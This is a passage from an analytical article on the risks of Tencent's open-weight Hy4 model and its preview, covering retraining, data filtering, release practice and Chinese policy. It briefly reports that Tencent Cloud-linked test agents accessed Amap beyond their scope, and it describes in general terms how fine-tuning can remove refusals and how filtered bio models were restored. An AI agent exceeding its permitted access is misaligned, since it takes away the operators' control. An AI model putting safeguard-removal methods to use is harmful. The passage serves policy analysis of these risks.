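The finding may also not hold for long. According to BigGo Finance, Yao Shunyu plans an "autonomous science lab" that would run complex experiments from start to finish. Such a lab needs AI that can turn knowledge into workable experiments, and Tencent cites the model's lack of that ability as reassurance. Tencent's research agent Hyra already shows how much a harness can add to a model, so a review of the model alone could underestimate what it can do within a larger system.

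At a science symposium, Yao predicted that AI's cyber and biological abilities would become strong enough to cause real harm, and urged Chinese and open-source developers to take this seriously. He also warned that the biological abilities may be harder to manage than the cyber ones.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent can cause harm even when its user means well, for example by deleting the wrong files or entering a system it has no permission to use. Tencent had a minor incident of this kind in October. InternetUA reports that agents linked to Tencent Cloud looked for information in Alibaba's map service Amap while browsing the web. Tencent was using the agents to test other companies' models. It said that its own Hunyuan models were not involved and that it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination. It promised tighter control of its agents' internet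 access and closer monitoring.

The incident shows that the software around a model also matters for safety, though it is not evidence of how Hy4 preview behaves. A company that runs the preview on its own servers has to set these limits itself.

There is some informal evidence about the full Hy4. 智东西 asked it to make a presentation from SpaceX's financial results. When a regional block prevented it from downloading one of the documents, it looked for the information elsewhere and mentioned the problem in its answer instead of inventing the contents. The journalists concluded that Hy4 in WorkBuddy rarely acted without authorisation. That is encouraging, but they were trying out ordinary office work, not looking for misbehaviour. A proper test would make misbehaviour useful, for example by leaving a password where the agent could find it and making the task easier if the agent used it.

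The full version can also do things the preview can't. In another of 智东西's trials, it operated WeChat through the screen and posted comments automatically, though slowly. This ability could help someone run a spam campaign, and restricting the cybersecurity data doesn't prevent that.

### Why downloadable weights are harder to control

A company that offers a model only through its own service can monitor requests, block dangerous ones and close accounts. It can also withdraw the model or add a new safeguard for everyone at once. Someone who runs downloaded weights on a private server avoids all of these controls.

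Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, and that training stays in the weights. But users can retrain the model, and Tencent supplies the tools and a guide for doing so. The tools have many legitimate uses, such as teaching the model an insurer's terminology, but they also work for someone who wants to weaken its refusals.

Retraining also takes far less computing power than building a model. By the rule of thumb for pre-training, further training on 10 million tokens would require about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, a hundred-thousandth of what pre-training requires for each trillion tokens. Hardware is still a barrier, since a model of this size needs a large server just to run, but it is a bigger obstacle for casual users than for governments or well-funded criminal groups.

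Leaving dangerous material out of training is a stronger protection because the model has no hidden knowledge for a user to unlock, but users can add the missing material later. Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe research on models trained on DNA and protein sequences in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*. Further training could sometimes quickly restore what the developers had left out. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that a non-expert with an AI coding agent undid this protection in one such model in a weekend. GovAI judged the added risk to be low because better models were already public.

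This evidence is indirect, because Hy4 is a language model and its known restrictions concern hacking. It still suggests that Tencent's testers should have tried retraining the full Hy4 before judging how dangerous it could become.

Tencent can't undo the preview's release. The licence is permanent, and Tencent put the files on four sites. At least one other Hugging Face account, AMAImedia, has its own compressed copy, along with the text of Tencent's model card and instructions for connecting the model to an agent program. Such copies would stay online if Tencent deleted the original page.

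These limits are a problem for Tencent's practice of releasing a preview first and fixing it later. This works for faults such as overlong reasoning, because users want the improvement and will switch to the new version, but someone who benefits from a missing safeguard has a reason to keep the old one.

### The case for releasing the weights

Anthropic and other American companies argue that the most advanced models must stay closed to prevent serious harm. Yao responds that open models can also strengthen defences, according to BigGo Finance. A hospital or bank that can't send its code to an outside service could run a downloaded model on its own servers to find and repair flaws in that code. So could a small software project that can't afford a closed model.

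Whether open models help defenders overall depends partly on how quickly defenders act. Defenders have some advantages because they can see their own code and check it before release. But attackers can exploit a flaw until every affected system has been repaired, and they need to find only one that hasn't. Open models are more likely to help defenders overall if a release comes with practical support for finding and repairing flaws.

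Released weights also allow closer outside scrutiny. Independent researchers can retrain a model to see which safeguards survive, or study its internal workings, without the developer's permission. The developer's own tests are a poor substitute, as Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) illustrated in *Security Stress Test*, where adversarial tests exposed how brittle DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards were. However, if researchers find a dangerous ability after the weights are out, they can warn people about it but can't remove it from existing copies.

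Withholding a single model often achieves little when similar ones are available. But every developer can justify a release this way, and the strongest model available to everyone keeps improving. The argument is weaker if developers hold back together. Techkoll reports that Moonshot placed similar limits on Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that leading Chinese companies began restricting the cyber abilities of their most advanced open models after several hacking incidents.

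### Chinese rules and commitments

One Chinese safety standard, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, supports the registration, testing and evaluation of generative AI services, mainly those that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao appears to fit that description, but model weights that someone downloads and runs privately fit it much less well.

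In early November, Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba helped draft a report on the safety of advanced AI for the World Internet Conference, held in China. BigGo Finance quotes the report's warning that better abilities in tasks such as designing pathogens were "potentially creating major public health risks". The report came out more than two months after Hy4 preview, so it can't have guided that release. Helping to write a warning is also a much weaker commitment than promising to withhold a model that fails a specified test.

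China's government has also raised the issue. In October its disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told the United Nations that combining AI with biological and chemical technology was making terrorist attacks easier. Tencent has promised to publish a system card covering the full Hy4's cyber and biological evaluations when it releases the weights.

TechNode reports that a safety evaluation card accompanied the weights on 20 November, 16 days after the launch. Until then, Tencent could have responded to a newly discovered danger by changing its service or delaying the weights. It gave up that option with the preview by releasing the weights on the first day.

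### What the later safeguards can achieve

A person with harmful intentions can choose whichever available model is most useful. If *A* stands for how much a model helps with a particular kind of attack, the help available to that person is

$$A_{\text{available}} = \max(A_{\text{preview}},\ A_{\text{full}},\ A_{\text{others}})$$

Suppose that, on an invented scale of how much a model helps with misuse, the preview scores 50 and the best rival open model scores 55. The full Hy4 would have scored 70 without restrictions but scores 52 with them. The restrictions then lower the most help available from 70 to the rival's 55. If the full Hy4 would have scored only 54 without restrictions, they change nothing, because the rival was already better. In both cases, the restrictions cannot lower the available help below the preview's 50.

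The safeguards can limit the risk that the full Hy4 adds, but they can't reduce the risk that the preview already created. Their value depends on how much better at attacks the full version would have been without them, and on how much of that difference an attacker could restore by retraining it. Tencent could estimate the difference by training two small models that are identical except that only one is trained on the restricted data. It could estimate how much an attacker could restore by having specialists try to retrain the full Hy4.

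The safeguards also matter because most users never try to get around them. A careless or curious user may get less help with something dangerous from the full version than from the preview. Fewer hosts now offer the preview, though anyone who rents a suitable server can still run its weights.

The same precautions would help Tencent more if it applied them to its next preview. It could first offer that model only through its own products, test both the original and a retrained version, and then publish the weights after seeing the results. Users would still find ordinary faults early, and Tencent could correct a dangerous one while it still controlled the model.
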